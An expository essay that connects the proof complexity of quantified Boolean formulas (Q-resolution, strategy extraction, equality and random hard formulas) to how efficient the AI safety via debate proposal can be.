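# What the Proof Complexity of Quantified Boolean Formulas Says About the Efficiency of AI Safety via Debate

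## How is a debate like a quantified Boolean formula?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue before a human judge who is weaker than either of them, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* and supported it with a theorem from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve. The theorem relies on a correspondence between debates and quantified Boolean formulas (QBFs), which are true-or-false formulas in which each variable is quantified by "for all" or "there exists".

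QBF proof complexity studies how long a written proof that a formula is false has to be. For some quite simple formulas, even the shortest proof is exponentially long. If a debate is a kind of QBF, an honest debater might seem to need exponentially long arguments too. Whether that is true depends on which part of a debate corresponds to which part of a formula.

### The evaluation game

A Boolean variable is either true (1) or false (0), and a Boolean formula joins such variables with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). A quantified Boolean formula (QBF) has two parts, a prefix and a matrix. The prefix lists the variables in a fixed order and puts a quantifier before each one, either ∀ ("for all") or ∃ ("there exists"). The matrix is the ordinary Boolean formula that follows. It is usually written as a series of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins variables and negated variables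 with "or".

Take the matrix (x ∨ u) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬u). The clause (x ∨ u) fails when both variables are 0, and the clause (¬x ∨ ¬u) fails when both are 1, so the matrix amounts to "x differs from u". It can follow either of two prefixes:

- ∀u ∃x (x ∨ u) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬u): for all u there exists x with x different from u.
- ∃x ∀u (x ∨ u) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬u): there exists an x that is different from every u.

The lecture notes *PSPACE-Complete Problems* give the same pair with different letters. The formula that begins with ∀u is true and the one that begins with ∃x is false, although they differ only in the order of their quantifiers. Treating each formula as a game shows why. An existential player sets the ∃ variables and tries to make the matrix true, while a universal player sets the ∀ variables and tries to make it false. They move in the order of the prefix. When u comes first, the existential player sees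 its value and gives x the opposite one, so the matrix is always true. When x comes first, the universal player can copy its value, which always makes the matrix false.

"Play the opposite" and "copy" are winning strategies, meaning rules that choose a player's next move using only the moves so far and win against every opponent. *Size, Cost, and Capacity* (Beyersdorff, Blinkhorn and Hinde, 2017) cites as folklore that a QBF is false exactly when the universal player has a winning strategy, and true exactly when the existential player has one. The proof is a short induction that works backward from the end of the game. Once every variable has a value, the matrix determines the winner. One move earlier, the player to move wins if at least one of the two available values leads to a winning position for that player, and otherwise the opponent wins. Repeating this step back to the start of the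 prefix shows that exactly one player can force a win.

### Time, memory and circuits

The same backward reasoning gives an algorithm for deciding any QBF. It tries both values of the first variable, solves the two smaller formulas that result, and combines the answers. With n variables, it visits 2ⁿ complete assignments, and 2ⁿ eventually grows much faster than a polynomial such as n³. At n = 10 the two are almost equal, at 1,024 and 1,000. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A machine that performs a billion steps a second would finish n³ steps in a millisecond but would need about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

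Complexity theorists sort problems by this kind of growth. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. NP contains the problems where a "yes" answer has short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is whether an ordinary Boolean formula has a satisfying assignment, where the assignment is the evidence. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The recursive algorithm for QBFs fits in PSPACE because it can reuse the memory from one branch on the next. Deciding whether a QBF is true is the standard example of a hardest problem in PSPACE, because any instance of a PSPACE problem can be translated in polynomial time into a QBF with the same answer. No one knows of short evidence like NP's that works for every true QBF.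 A single assignment isn't enough, because the existential player's choices have to depend on what the universal player does.

A Boolean circuit is a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates with a fixed number of inputs, and its size is the number of gates. Hirsch (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, defines P/poly as the class of problems solvable by a family of polynomial-size circuits, one for each input length. The circuits must exist, but there need not be an efficient way to find them. Circuits are a natural way to write down a strategy. A certificate for a QBF is a complete winning strategy, usually written as one circuit for each variable the player controls.

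The claim that fast algorithms cannot solve every problem in PSPACE is still a conjecture. In late November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP≠VNP, an algebraic analogue of P≠NP. The next day Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that P≠NP itself still lacked a proof and put its probability at 96%. Aaronson had earlier lowered that estimate from 97% to 95%, when the two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow any algorithm for satisfiability must be. Separating P from PSPACE should be easier than proving P≠NP, because P = PSPACE would imply P = NP. But Bun (2023), in *Savitch's Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness*, described the separation as still far off, and neither of these 2026 results achieves it.

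### The debate game

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, but both agents may give the same answer, so neither has to lie.

Irving and colleagues use the choice of where to go on vacation as their running example. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice replies that Bali is out because the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob counters that expedited service takes only two weeks. The agents follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, instead of surveying beaches, temperatures and prices. An agent who switches position halfway ("no, Hawaii!") loses. The hope is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical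 question for each setting.

To prove a theorem, "AI Safety via Debate" replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time and outputs one bit. If H answers the question q with no help, it can decide only problems in P. If Alice makes one statement x, she can win exactly when ∃x H(q, x) = 1, which gives NP. If Bob can then reply with y, Alice can force a win exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning she has a statement that wins whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds a quantifier. A fixed number of turns gives one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question gives PSPACE.

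The prefix of the formula is the speaking order, the matrix is the judge, and a complete assignment to the variables is a transcript. (The judge is an algorithm rather than a formula, but for a fixed input length a polynomial-time algorithm can be written as a circuit of polynomial size, and extra ∃ variables at the end of the prefix can record the value of each gate.) Alice, who argues for "yes", is the existential player, and Bob is the universal player. Results about false formulas are relevant to debate because, when the formula is false, Bob is the honest debater and can win only through a winning strategy for the universal player.

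### Why optimal debate decides PSPACE

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, over polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. Their two-sentence proof uses a textbook theorem that turns any PSPACE problem into a formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) with polynomially many variables. In the corresponding debate, the debaters take turns choosing values for the variables, and H is the judge. The difficult part is proving the textbook theorem, which Bun's lecture notes do through a game much like a debate.

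Suppose a machine solves the problem in polynomial memory. Its configuration at any instant consists of its internal state, the position of its reading head and the contents of its memory. A configuration fits into m bits, where m is polynomial in the input length. The machine answers "yes" exactly when its steps lead from the starting configuration to an accepting one. There are at most 2ᵐ configurations, so if the machine reaches an accepting one, it does so within 2ᵐ steps. Even for m = 100, a record of those steps can be too long for any judge to read.

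Alice claims that the history exists and names the configuration the machine reaches halfway through. Bob chooses which half to dispute. Alice then names the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and after m rounds only a single step is left, which the judge checks against the machine's rules. If the history exists, Alice can name the true midpoint in every round, and Bob never finds a step that breaks the rules. If it doesn't exist, at least one half must be impossible whatever midpoint Alice names, because two possible halves would together form the history she claims. Bob can pick an impossible half every time, so the last step breaks the rules.

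Bun writes this game as a QBF by stating that there is a midpoint such that, for every pair of endpoints (a, b), if the pair is either start-and-midpoint or midpoint-and-end, then the machine gets from a to b. The "for every" represents Bob's choice of which half to attack. It also keeps the total length of order m², because the formula for half the distance appears only once. The more obvious formula, "there exists a midpoint such that the first half works and the second half works", contains two copies of the formula for half the distance, four copies of the next one down, and so on, which makes its length exponential.

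Irving and colleagues give an arithmetic version in which the debaters count the primes up to some large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. They keep halving until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

The proposal to train AI systems by this game was new in 2018, but none of the mathematics was. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits Chandra and Stockmeyer with showing in 1976 that polynomial-time debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

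### Debaters without limits

In the midpoint game, Alice has to know what the machine's memory holds after 2⁹⁹ steps. The theorem assumes she can, because Irving and colleagues give the debaters arbitrary computing power and restrict only the judge. They write that "these complexity class arguments are analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They infer from the analogy that, in principle, supervision need not be the bottleneck if the models are strong enough.

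Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue more forcefully in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the existence of a winning strategy does not mean a debater can find it. They doubt that any AI system, however capable, will solve worst-case NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a system seems to do so, they think it has probably learned something about which instances tend to occur in the world. This is a reasonable objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but it does not challenge the theorem itself. It also shifts the question from whether the honest debater can win to what resources winning requires, and there is more than one kind of resource to consider.

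### Three quantities

Irving and colleagues use the board game Go as an example. Two strong players can debate which side wins from a given position by playing the game out, while a novice judges by checking that the moves follow the rules and counting the score.

A transcript's length is the number of moves in the game it records, and professional games of Go very rarely pass 400 moves. In a QBF, the length equals the number of variables, whatever the players do. The midpoint game with m = 100 has 100 rounds, each with a 100-bit configuration from Alice and one bit from Bob, so its transcript is about 10,100 bits, a little more than a kilobyte. Short transcripts depend on a limit on the number of moves, since Irving and colleagues also mention artificial games of Go that last more than 10⁴⁷ moves. The judge may not need to read the whole transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen,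 Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that any question a polynomial-length debate can decide can also be decided by a debate in which the judge reads a number of bits only logarithmic in the input length. This result too assumes all-powerful debaters.

Choosing an honest move can take far more computation than the debate's transcript shows. To count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, Alice and Bob need about 100 halvings, but the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite for finding Alice's opening number takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, roughly 10¹⁵. In their small experiment with handwritten digits, two programs revealed six pixels of an image, one at a time, to a weak classifier acting as judge, and before each pixel the program tried out 10,000 continuations. (Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.) When choosing a move takes more computation than a debater can do, an honest debater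 may lose despite being right, for instance by failing to find the flaw in a deliberately obfuscated argument.

The size of a full written refutation is a separate matter. One finished game of Go is evidence about who was winning, but the reason for the result is the tree of everything the players could have done instead, and there are more than 10²⁵ ways to play just the first ten moves on an empty board. A complete justification has to deal with every move the loser might have tried. For a false QBF, this justification can be a refutation, which derives the formula's falsity using a fixed set of checkable rules called a proof system. A refutation can be far shorter than the tree, because one line may cover many branches, but sometimes it is still long. The debaters never have to write it. Drucker makes a similar observation about strategies, which are exponential in size when a player lists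 every response, although any one debate uses only a small portion.

No published work appears to apply proof complexity's QBF results to debate directly, so comparing the size of a refutation with the length of a debate and the work of choosing honest moves is an inference from two separate literatures. A family of formulas from Beyersdorff and colleagues shows how much these three quantities can differ. Each formula has 3n variables, and the universal player wins by copying n bits that the existential player has just chosen. With n = 100, the transcript is 300 bits long and each honest move copies one bit, but every refutation of the formula in QU-Resolution, a standard proof system for QBFs, has at least 2¹⁰⁰ lines.

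## How is a false formula refuted, and what does the refutation teach a player?

A winning strategy for the universal player shows that a QBF is false, but such a strategy is hard to check. Even when it is written out as circuits, a checker has to make sure that no sequence of moves by the existential player beats it. Beyersdorff, Chew and Janota (2022), in *New Resolution-based QBF Calculi and Their Proof Complexity*, point out that this check is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as showing that an ordinary Boolean formula has no satisfying assignment. A refutation avoids this problem because a program can verify its steps one at a time. In the systems described here, a player can also extract a winning strategy from the refutation with little computation.

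### Proof systems and simulation

A proof system must allow a program to check any proof in time polynomial in the proof's length. It must also be sound, meaning that only correct statements have proofs, and complete, meaning that every correct statement has one. A refutation is a proof of the statement "this QBF is false". The definition limits the time for checking but not the length of the proof. Even a table of the whole game, with all 2ⁿ assignments, would qualify as a refutation, because a program can check it in time polynomial in the table's size.

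The same formula can have a short refutation in one system and only long ones in another, so length must be stated relative to a system. The standard way to compare two systems is simulation. *Quantified Boolean Formulas* (Beyersdorff, Janota and colleagues, 2021) says that system S simulates system P if there is a polynomial p such that, whenever P has a proof of length ℓ, S has a proof of the same statement of length at most p(ℓ). S "p-simulates" P if an algorithm can also translate P's proofs into S's in polynomial time. S is stronger than P if S simulates P but P does not simulate S. If neither simulates the other, they are incomparable.

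A family of formulas with polynomial-size proofs in S but not in P shows that P does not simulate S. If a family has only exponentially long proofs in S, the same is true in every system that S simulates, but a stronger system may have short proofs.

### The rules of Q-resolution

Q-resolution is the basic proof system for QBFs. Kleine Büning, Karpinski and Flögel introduced it in 1995 by extending resolution, a well-studied system for formulas without quantifiers. A refutation is a list of clauses that ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. Each clause on the list either comes from the matrix or follows from earlier clauses by one of two rules. (A literal, in what follows, is a variable or its negation.)

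The first rule, resolution, derives the clause C ∨ D from the clauses C ∨ x and D ∨ ¬x, where x is an existential variable and C and D stand for the remaining literals. If both original clauses are true, then C must be true when x is 0 and D must be true when x is 1, so C ∨ D is true in either case.

The second rule, universal reduction, deletes a universal literal from a clause if every existential variable in the clause comes before the literal's variable in the prefix. By the time the universal player sets that variable, the existential player has already made every choice that affects the clause. The universal player can then make the literal false, so the existential player has to satisfy the clause without it.

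Under both rules, no clause may contain a variable together with its negation. Without this restriction, the true formula ∀u ∃x (x ∨ u) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬u) could be refuted. Resolving its two clauses on x would produce (u ∨ ¬u), and universal reduction would then delete both literals, leaving the empty clause. Changing the prefix to ∃x ∀u makes the formula false and gives it a legal refutation. Reduction turns the two clauses into (x) and (¬x), and resolving these on x gives the empty clause. In the true formula, reduction can't delete u or ¬u from the original clauses because x comes after u in the prefix.

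### A complete refutation

Adding one existential variable to the false formula gives an example that uses both rules in turn:

∃x ∀u ∃t (x ∨ u ∨ ¬t) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬u ∨ ¬t) ∧ (t)

The last clause forces the existential player to set t to 1, which leaves the two clauses of the smaller formula, so the universal player still wins by copying x. In Q-resolution, the refutation has eight lines:

1. (x ∨ u ∨ ¬t), from the matrix
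2. (¬x ∨ ¬u ∨ ¬t), from the matrix
3. (t), from the matrix
4. (x ∨ u), by resolving lines 1 and 3 on t
5. (¬x ∨ ¬u), by resolving lines 2 and 3 on t
6. (x), by deleting u from line 4
7. (¬x), by deleting ¬u from line 5
8. the empty clause, by resolving lines 6 and 7 on x

Universal reduction cannot delete u from line 1, because that clause contains t and the existential player sets t after seeing u. Resolution has to remove t first.

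Line 6, (x), is a statement about the game: if the existential player chooses x = 0, the universal player has a winning reply, which is to set u to 0 and make the deleted literal false. Line 7 likewise corresponds to the reply u = 1 when x is 1. Any assignment that satisfies the matrix also satisfies line 4, (x ∨ u), but it need not satisfy line 6, since x = 0, u = 1, t = 1 makes every clause of the matrix true.

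### Resolving on universal variables, and expanding them

Van Gelder's QU-resolution, from 2012, keeps both rules but also allows resolution on universal variables. Any Q-resolution refutation is also a QU-resolution refutation, so QU-resolution simulates Q-resolution. Q-resolution does not simulate QU-resolution, because the formulas that Kleine Büning, Karpinski and Flögel proposed as hard cases for Q-resolution require exponentially long refutations in that system but have short ones in QU-resolution.

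The expansion system ∀Exp+Res, due to Janota and Marques-Silva, first removes the universal variables. The existential player may answer the two values of a universal variable differently, so the system makes a separate copy of each later existential variable for each value. In the example, t becomes t₀, the answer when u = 0, and t₁, the answer when u = 1. Substituting both values of u into the matrix and dropping the clauses that become true leaves (x ∨ ¬t₀), (t₀), (¬x ∨ ¬t₁) and (t₁). Ordinary resolution then refutes these clauses in three steps. Resolving on x gives (¬t₀ ∨ ¬t₁), resolving that with (t₀) gives (¬t₁), and resolving that with (t₁) gives the empty clause.

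A formula with k universal variables can have 2ᵏ cases, so full expansion is often impractical. But a refutation needs only enough cases to reach a contradiction. For instance, the case u = 0 is enough to refute ∀u ∃x (u ∨ x) ∧ (u ∨ ¬x).

Beyersdorff, Chew and Janota compared eight resolution systems for QBFs, including two hybrids they designed. Q-resolution and ∀Exp+Res are incomparable, with an exponential gap in each direction. The simpler hybrid, IR-calc, can expand a universal variable partway through a refutation, and it simulates both Q-resolution and ∀Exp+Res.

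### Extracting a strategy

Strategy extraction is a procedure that takes a refutation and produces a winning strategy for the universal player in time polynomial in the refutation's size. Balabanov and Jiang (2012), in *Unified QBF Certification and its Applications*, gave a particularly simple version for Q-resolution. It reads the refutation from top to bottom and builds a list of instructions for each universal variable u:

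- Where reduction turns C ∨ u into C, add "if C is false, set u to 0".
- Where reduction turns C ∨ ¬u into C, add "if C is false, set u to 1".
- At the end, add a default, such as "otherwise set u to 0".

During the game, the universal player follows the first instruction whose condition holds. If reductions delete the rightmost universal literals first, C contains only variables that come before u in the prefix, so the player already knows their values when choosing u.

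The eight-line refutation contains two reductions. Line 6 deletes u and leaves (x), which gives "if x is 0, set u to 0". Line 7 deletes ¬u and leaves (¬x), which gives "if x is 1, set u to 1". Together they amount to "set u equal to x", the copying strategy that wins the game.

This works for every Q-resolution refutation. Suppose the universal player follows the lists but loses, so that every clause of the matrix is true at the end of the game. The empty clause is false, so the refutation has a first false clause. That clause must come from reduction, because the matrix clauses are all true and two true clauses always have a true resolvent. Say the step deleted u from C ∨ u. Since C ∨ u is true and C is false, u is 1. But all the earlier clauses are true, so none of the earlier instructions for u applied. The first to apply was therefore the instruction from this step, which sets u to 0.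 This contradiction shows that the universal player cannot have lost. The argument for ¬u is the same with the values exchanged.

Extraction takes time linear in the size of the refutation, and the list for each variable has at most one instruction per reduction step, apart from the default. Balabanov and Jiang give a larger example with the prefix ∃a ∀x ∃b ∀y ∃c and five reductions. Two of these yield the rule "set x equal to a". The other three produce a list for y:

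- if a is 0 and b is 1, set y to 1;
- if a, x and b are all 0, set y to 0;
- if a and x are 1 and b is 0, set y to 1.

The conditions for y may mention x, even though x is another universal variable, because the universal player has already chosen it.

A slightly older method works during the game instead of preparing lists in advance. Goultiaeva, Van Gelder and Bacchus, in *A Uniform Approach for Generating Proofs and Strategies*, introduced it in 2011, and later papers call it round-based extraction. The universal player keeps a copy of the refutation and updates it in every round:

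1. Substitute the existential player's latest move into the refutation, drop the clauses that have become true, and shorten the others. What is left is a refutation of the formula that remains to be played.
2. Find the clause from which the last reduction derives the empty clause. It contains only universal literals from the block of variables that comes next.
3. Set those variables so that the literals are false, choose any values for other variables in the block, substitute these values too, and wait for the next move.

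If the existential player opens the example with x = 1, line 1 becomes true and disappears. Line 2 shrinks to (¬u ∨ ¬t). Resolving it with (t) gives (¬u), and reduction then gives the empty clause. The universal player responds by making (¬u) false, which means setting u = 1. If the existential player opens with x = 0, the same procedure leaves (u), and the universal player replies with u = 0.

Beyersdorff and colleagues explain that the third step needs care because substituting the wrong universal move may invalidate the refutation, whereas substituting any existential move leaves it valid. The wrong universal move could make the clause before a reduction true and the clause after it false, which would break the derivation there. The universal player avoids this by reading the reply from the refutation. A similar procedure works for ∀Exp+Res. After x = 1, the rest of the example's refutation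 uses only t₁, the copy of t for the case u = 1, so the universal player sets u to 1.

### Writing the strategy into the proof

Merge resolution makes extraction unnecessary because its refutations build the strategy as they go. *Building Strategies into QBF Proofs* (Beyersdorff, Blinkhorn and Mahajan, 2021) presents it as the first QBF system to do this. Each line pairs a clause containing only existential literals with a partial strategy for each universal variable. If the existential player's moves make the clause false, following the partial strategies makes at least one clause of the matrix false.

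In the running example, the three clauses of the matrix become (x ∨ ¬t) with "u = 0", (¬x ∨ ¬t) with "u = 1", and (t) with no instruction for u. Resolving the first and third on t gives (x) with "u = 0", and resolving the second and third gives (¬x) with "u = 1". The last step resolves these two results on x, but their instructions for u conflict. Since the universal player sees x before choosing u, the system can combine them into "if x is 0, set u to 0, otherwise set u to 1". The sixth line is the empty clause with the complete strategy of copying x.

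Two strategies for u cannot be combined this way when the resolved variable comes after u, because the universal player would need to know a value that the opponent has not yet chosen. The step is then legal only if one line has no instruction for u or both have the same one. Deciding whether two arbitrary strategies agree can be hard, so the system stores strategies as small branching programs and treats two as equal only if they match after renumbering, which is easy to check (Beyersdorff, Blinkhorn and colleagues, 2020, *Hard QBFs for Merge Resolution*). The same paper proves that merge resolution and QU-resolution are incomparable.

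### From strategies to the length of proofs

Extraction also gives a way to prove that refutations must be long. Suppose a refutation of size s always yields a winning strategy of size at most p(s), where p is a polynomial. If all of a formula's winning strategies are exponentially large, then p(s) must be exponentially large, and so must s. This bound applies to every possible refutation of the formula in the system.

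Beyersdorff, Chew and Janota turned this observation into a general method. They choose a function that requires large circuits of some kind, then write a false QBF in which the universal player can win only by computing that function. A short refutation would yield a small circuit of that kind for the function, so every refutation must be long.

The kind of circuit depends on the proof system. Q-resolution yields lists of if-then instructions, which small circuits of constant depth can carry out. A function that is hard for such circuits, such as deciding whether an odd number of bits are 1, therefore forces long Q-resolution refutations, even if an ordinary computer can evaluate it quickly. In the algebraic systems that *Semi-Algebraic Proof Systems for QBF* (2025) covers, the sign of a polynomial determines each move of the extracted strategy. "Complex" means complex for the type of strategy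 that the system produces, so a long refutation does not by itself show that the moves are hard to compute.

In some proof systems, a refutation must be at least as large as the number of different replies a player needs to win. The copying player in the example needs two replies, u = 0 and u = 1. Round-based extraction reads the first from a clause that contains u and the second from a clause that contains ¬u. The rules forbid a clause that contains both a variable and its negation, so the refutation needs at least two clauses. *Towards Understanding the Complexity of CAQE* (2026) proves a bound of this type for the core procedure of CAQE, a program that solves QBFs. From any refutation the procedure produces, one can efficiently extract a winning strategy that uses, at each block of universal variables, no more different replies than the refutation has steps. So if every winning strategy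 needs a huge number of different replies at some block, the refutation is huge too, even if the rule for choosing among them is simple.

### A playbook for the honest debater

Goultiaeva and colleagues summarize their result as "the proof is a representation of the winning strategy". This suggests that a debater can use a refutation to choose moves, although applying the result to debate is an inference from the extraction theorems.

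Suppose the formula that encodes a debate is false, so Bob is the honest debater, and he has a Q-resolution refutation with a million lines. Balabanov and Jiang's procedure turns the refutation into a list for each of his variables, with at most a million instructions plus the default. Before each move, Bob goes down the list for that variable until a condition holds, then plays the value it gives. He doesn't have to consider what Alice might do later, and the refutation doesn't appear in the transcript.

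When the formula is true, Alice needs a strategy for the existential player, which Balabanov and Jiang's method can also extract in linear time. The method starts from a proof that the formula is true, written in a dual system that works with literals joined by "and" instead of "or".

Not every proof system has strategy extraction. *Towards Uniform Certification in QBF* (Chew and Slivovsky, 2022) reports that two of the most powerful systems, G and QRAT, have it only if P = PSPACE. Extraction also works in only one direction, because an easy winning strategy, such as copying, does not guarantee a short refutation. The extraction theorems put an upper bound on the computation Bob needs to use a refutation, but not on the computation he needs to find one, which can be large even when a short refutation exists.

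## Why do some false formulas have only enormous refutations?

In the formula with the eight-line refutation, the universal player wins by copying one bit. If the player has to copy n bits instead, every Q-resolution refutation has at least 2ⁿ lines. Few such families of formulas are known. In *Classes of Hard Formulas for QBF Resolution*, Schleitzer and Beyersdorff name four prominent ones that are more or less all the field has to work with: the equality formulas, the parity formulas, the formulas of Kleine Büning, Karpinski and Flögel, and the completion-principle formulas. Their refutations are long for different reasons, but never because the winning player's moves are hard to compute.

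### Too many different replies

The copying formulas are the equality formulas, which Beyersdorff and colleagues introduced in *Size, Cost, and Capacity*. The nth one has the prefix ∃x₁…xₙ ∀u₁…uₙ ∃t₁…tₙ and 2n + 1 clauses:

- (xᵢ ∨ uᵢ ∨ ¬tᵢ) and (¬xᵢ ∨ ¬uᵢ ∨ ¬tᵢ), for each i from 1 to n
- (t₁ ∨ t₂ ∨ … ∨ tₙ)

If uᵢ equals xᵢ, one clause of the ith pair can be true only if tᵢ is 0. If uᵢ differs from xᵢ, both clauses are true and tᵢ can be 1. A universal player who copies every bit therefore forces every t to 0, which makes the long clause false. This is the only winning strategy, because after a single wrong copy the existential player can win by setting the corresponding t to 1 and the others to 0. The existential player can open with any string of n bits, so the universal player needs 2ⁿ different replies.

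In QU-resolution, each of these replies needs its own clause. Suppose the existential player opens with the string b. Round-based extraction substitutes b into the refutation and takes the universal player's reply from a clause that contains only u variables. Any reply that makes this clause false wins. If the clause left out some uᵢ, the universal player could choose either value for uᵢ and still win, but b is the only winning reply. The clause must therefore contain all n of the u variables, each with the sign that b makes false. Substitution only shortens clauses, so the original refutation has a clause containing the same n literals.

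Any other opening differs from b in at least one bit. A clause that served both openings would contain both uᵢ and ¬uᵢ for some i, which the rules forbid. Each opening therefore needs its own clause, so the refutation has at least 2ⁿ clauses. With n = 2, the openings 00, 01, 10 and 11 require four separate clauses, containing (u₁ ∨ u₂), (u₁ ∨ ¬u₂), (¬u₁ ∨ u₂) and (¬u₁ ∨ ¬u₂) respectively.

Expansion doesn't help, because a refutation in ∀Exp+Res has to include all 2ⁿ assignments to the u variables. Suppose it leaves out some assignment b. The existential player can set the x variables to b and then has a good answer in every remaining case, since some uᵢ differs from xᵢ in each of them. The clauses for those cases are therefore satisfiable, so they can't be refuted.

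### Cost and capacity

Beyersdorff and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about any false QBF, using two numbers. One is the formula's cost. For each winning strategy of the universal player, they count the different replies it uses at each block of universal variables and take the largest count. The cost is the smallest such count over all winning strategies. For the nth equality formula it is 2ⁿ.

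The capacity belongs to the refutation and measures how many different replies a single line can supply. Take a line in which the last variables, in the order of the prefix, are universal. A response map for the line picks values for those variables, given the values of the earlier ones, and makes the line false whenever that is possible. Some lines have a response map that always picks the same reply, while others need several replies. The capacity is the largest number that any line of the refutation needs. The size-cost-capacity theorem then gives, for every refutation π of a formula Φ,

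size(π) ≥ cost(Φ) / capacity(π).

The proof works by counting replies. Extraction takes every reply from some line, no line supplies more replies than the capacity, and at some block the extracted strategy uses at least as many replies as the cost.

Applying the theorem to a proof system requires a bound on the capacity of its lines. For a clause, the universal player needs only one reply, the one that makes all the clause's universal literals false. Clauses therefore have capacity 1, and every QU-resolution refutation is at least as long as the formula's cost. In Cutting Planes, the lines are linear inequalities with integer coefficients. In the line x + 2u − 3v ≥ 0, the universal player does best with u = 0 and v = 1 whatever x is, and every such line has capacity 1 for the same reason. Cutting Planes refutations of ordinary formulas without quantifiers can be exponentially smaller than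 resolution refutations, but its refutations of the equality formulas still have size at least 2ⁿ.

The lines of a Polynomial Calculus refutation are polynomial equations, and a single equation can need more than one reply. For example, x(1 − u) + (1 − x)u = 0 holds exactly when x equals u, so the universal player has to answer u = 1 − x to make it false, and that reply differs for each value of x. Beyersdorff and colleagues use linear algebra to show that a line never needs more replies than it has monomials. Size in this system counts monomials, so a refutation's capacity is at most its size, and its size is therefore at least the square root of the cost. For n = 100, that lower bound is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

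The theorem no longer gives a useful lower bound when a line can express that some uᵢ differs from xᵢ. Such a line has capacity 2ⁿ, and systems that allow it have short refutations of the equality formulas.

### Random formulas

Beyersdorff and colleagues construct formulas with randomly drawn clauses, which addresses the possible objection that the equality formulas are a curiosity, built by hand to have one winning strategy. The construction has n groups, and group i contains a set Yᵢ of n existential variables, a set Xᵢ of m universal variables, and cn random clauses, each with two literals from Yᵢ and one from Xᵢ. The prefix is ∃Y₁…Yₙ ∀X₁…Xₙ ∃t₁…tₙ. As in the equality formulas, every clause of group i also contains ¬tᵢ, and a final clause requires at least one t to be 1. The universal player therefore has to win in all n groups at once.

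The result holds for any constants 1 < c < 2 and ε > 0, provided m is at most (1 − ε) log₂ n. With probability approaching 1 as n grows, the formula is false and every refutation in QU-resolution, or in the QBF versions of Cutting Planes and Polynomial Calculus, has size at least 2^(k·n^ε) for some constant k > 0. For example, if ε = ½ and n = 256, each group has 256 existential variables and at most four universal ones.

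Keeping c above 1 makes it very likely that no assignment satisfies the two-literal existential parts of a group's clauses. Some clause then has both of its Y literals false, and the universal player wins the group by making that clause's X literal false too. Keeping c below 2 means that no fixed reply is likely to win a group. A fixed reply makes about half the clauses true through their X literals, and the remaining clauses, roughly cn/2, are few enough for the existential player to satisfy.

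So most groups need at least two replies, but we can't just multiply these numbers, because the universal player may let the reply in one group depend on the moves in another. Beyersdorff and colleagues count openings instead. Let N = 2ᵐ be the number of possible replies in a group, and take k groups with no fixed winning reply. In each group, every reply loses to some opening. Choosing one such opening per reply and combining the choices across the groups gives Nᵏ openings, possibly with repeats. Any single combined reply wins against at most (N − 1)ᵏ of them, so the player needs at least (N/(N − 1))ᵏ replies. With k proportional to n, this gives the stated bound.

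These formulas are less random than their name suggests, since they keep the basic structure of the equality formulas. They also have about n² variables, so the bound grows more slowly relative to the formula's length. But they show that large cost does not depend on a unique winning strategy or a particular list of clauses. The winning player still has little work to do, since replying in a group only requires searching that group's cn clauses for one whose Y literals are both false.

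### The formulas of Kleine Büning, Karpinski and Flögel

The oldest hard family dates from the 1995 paper that introduced Q-resolution. Apart from the variables' names and one extra variable at the start, the nth formula has the prefix ∃y₁z₁ ∀u₁ ∃y₂z₂ ∀u₂ … ∃yₙzₙ ∀uₙ ∃f₁…fₙ and these clauses:

- (¬y₁ ∨ ¬z₁)
- (yₖ ∨ ¬uₖ ∨ ¬yₖ₊₁ ∨ ¬zₖ₊₁) and (zₖ ∨ uₖ ∨ ¬yₖ₊₁ ∨ ¬zₖ₊₁), for each k below n
- (yₙ ∨ ¬uₙ ∨ ¬f₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬fₙ) and (zₙ ∨ uₙ ∨ ¬f₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬fₙ)
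- (uₖ ∨ fₖ) and (¬uₖ ∨ fₖ), for each k from 1 to n

The opening clause forces the existential player to set y₁ or z₁ to 0. The universal player replies by copying z₁ into u₁. One of the next two clauses then shrinks to (¬y₂ ∨ ¬z₂), which forces the existential player to set y₂ or z₂ to 0 in the same way. After n rounds, the existential player must set some f to 0. But the last group of clauses forces every f to be 1, whatever the u variables are, so the existential player loses.

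QU-resolution refutes the formula in a number of steps proportional to n. For each k, it resolves (uₖ ∨ fₖ) with (¬uₖ ∨ fₖ) on the universal variable uₖ to get (fₖ). It then uses these clauses to remove the f variables from the long clauses, and reduces what is left to (yₙ) and (zₙ). From there it works backward through the pairs until it contradicts the opening clause.

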